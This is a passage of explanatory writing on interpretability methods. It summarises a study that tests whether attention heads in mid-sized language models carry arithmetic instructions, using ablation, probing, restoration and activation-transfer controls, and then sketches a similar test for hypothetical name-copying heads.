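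*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tests role claims more directly. Quirke worked with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and five kinds of simple problem, such as arithmetic and questions about dates. He asked four things about selected heads:

- Does ablating the head damage the task?
- Can a simple classifier read the task from the head's activation?
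- Does restoring the activation in the same prompt repair the damage?
- Does moving the activation to another prompt make the model perform the first prompt's computation?

Ablating five heads in a Qwen model lowered the log-probability of the right answer to problems about clock times by 1.875. The largest drop on any other kind of problem was 0.486. Restoring the leading head's activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it, and the task was readable from the selected heads. These results suggest that the leading head might carry an instruction to add or subtract.

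Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition problem to a matching subtraction problem, and the log-probability of the addition problem's answer rose by 1.209. In a control, the activation came from a problem that required the same computation as the target, and the rise was larger, at 1.338. The transfer had moved general information about the prompt, not the operation. Without the control, the rise of 1.209 would have looked like good evidence for the head's proposed role.

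None of the heads that Quirke put through the transfer test passed it cleanly. But the full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type, and it may miss some instructions that a head carries. The same kind of intervention raised a Qwen model's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but failed when the prompt explicitly specified a different task. The heads may therefore still carry a reusable instruction, but the failures show that a further test can fail to confirm a role that damage, readability and repair all suggest.

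For the six invented heads, the researcher could register a similar test of whether each head copies the name it attends to. The researcher would force each head to attend to the wrong name instead of the right one and predict that the wrong name's logit rises by about as much as the right name's did. A head that only strengthens whichever name the model already favours should fail this test.
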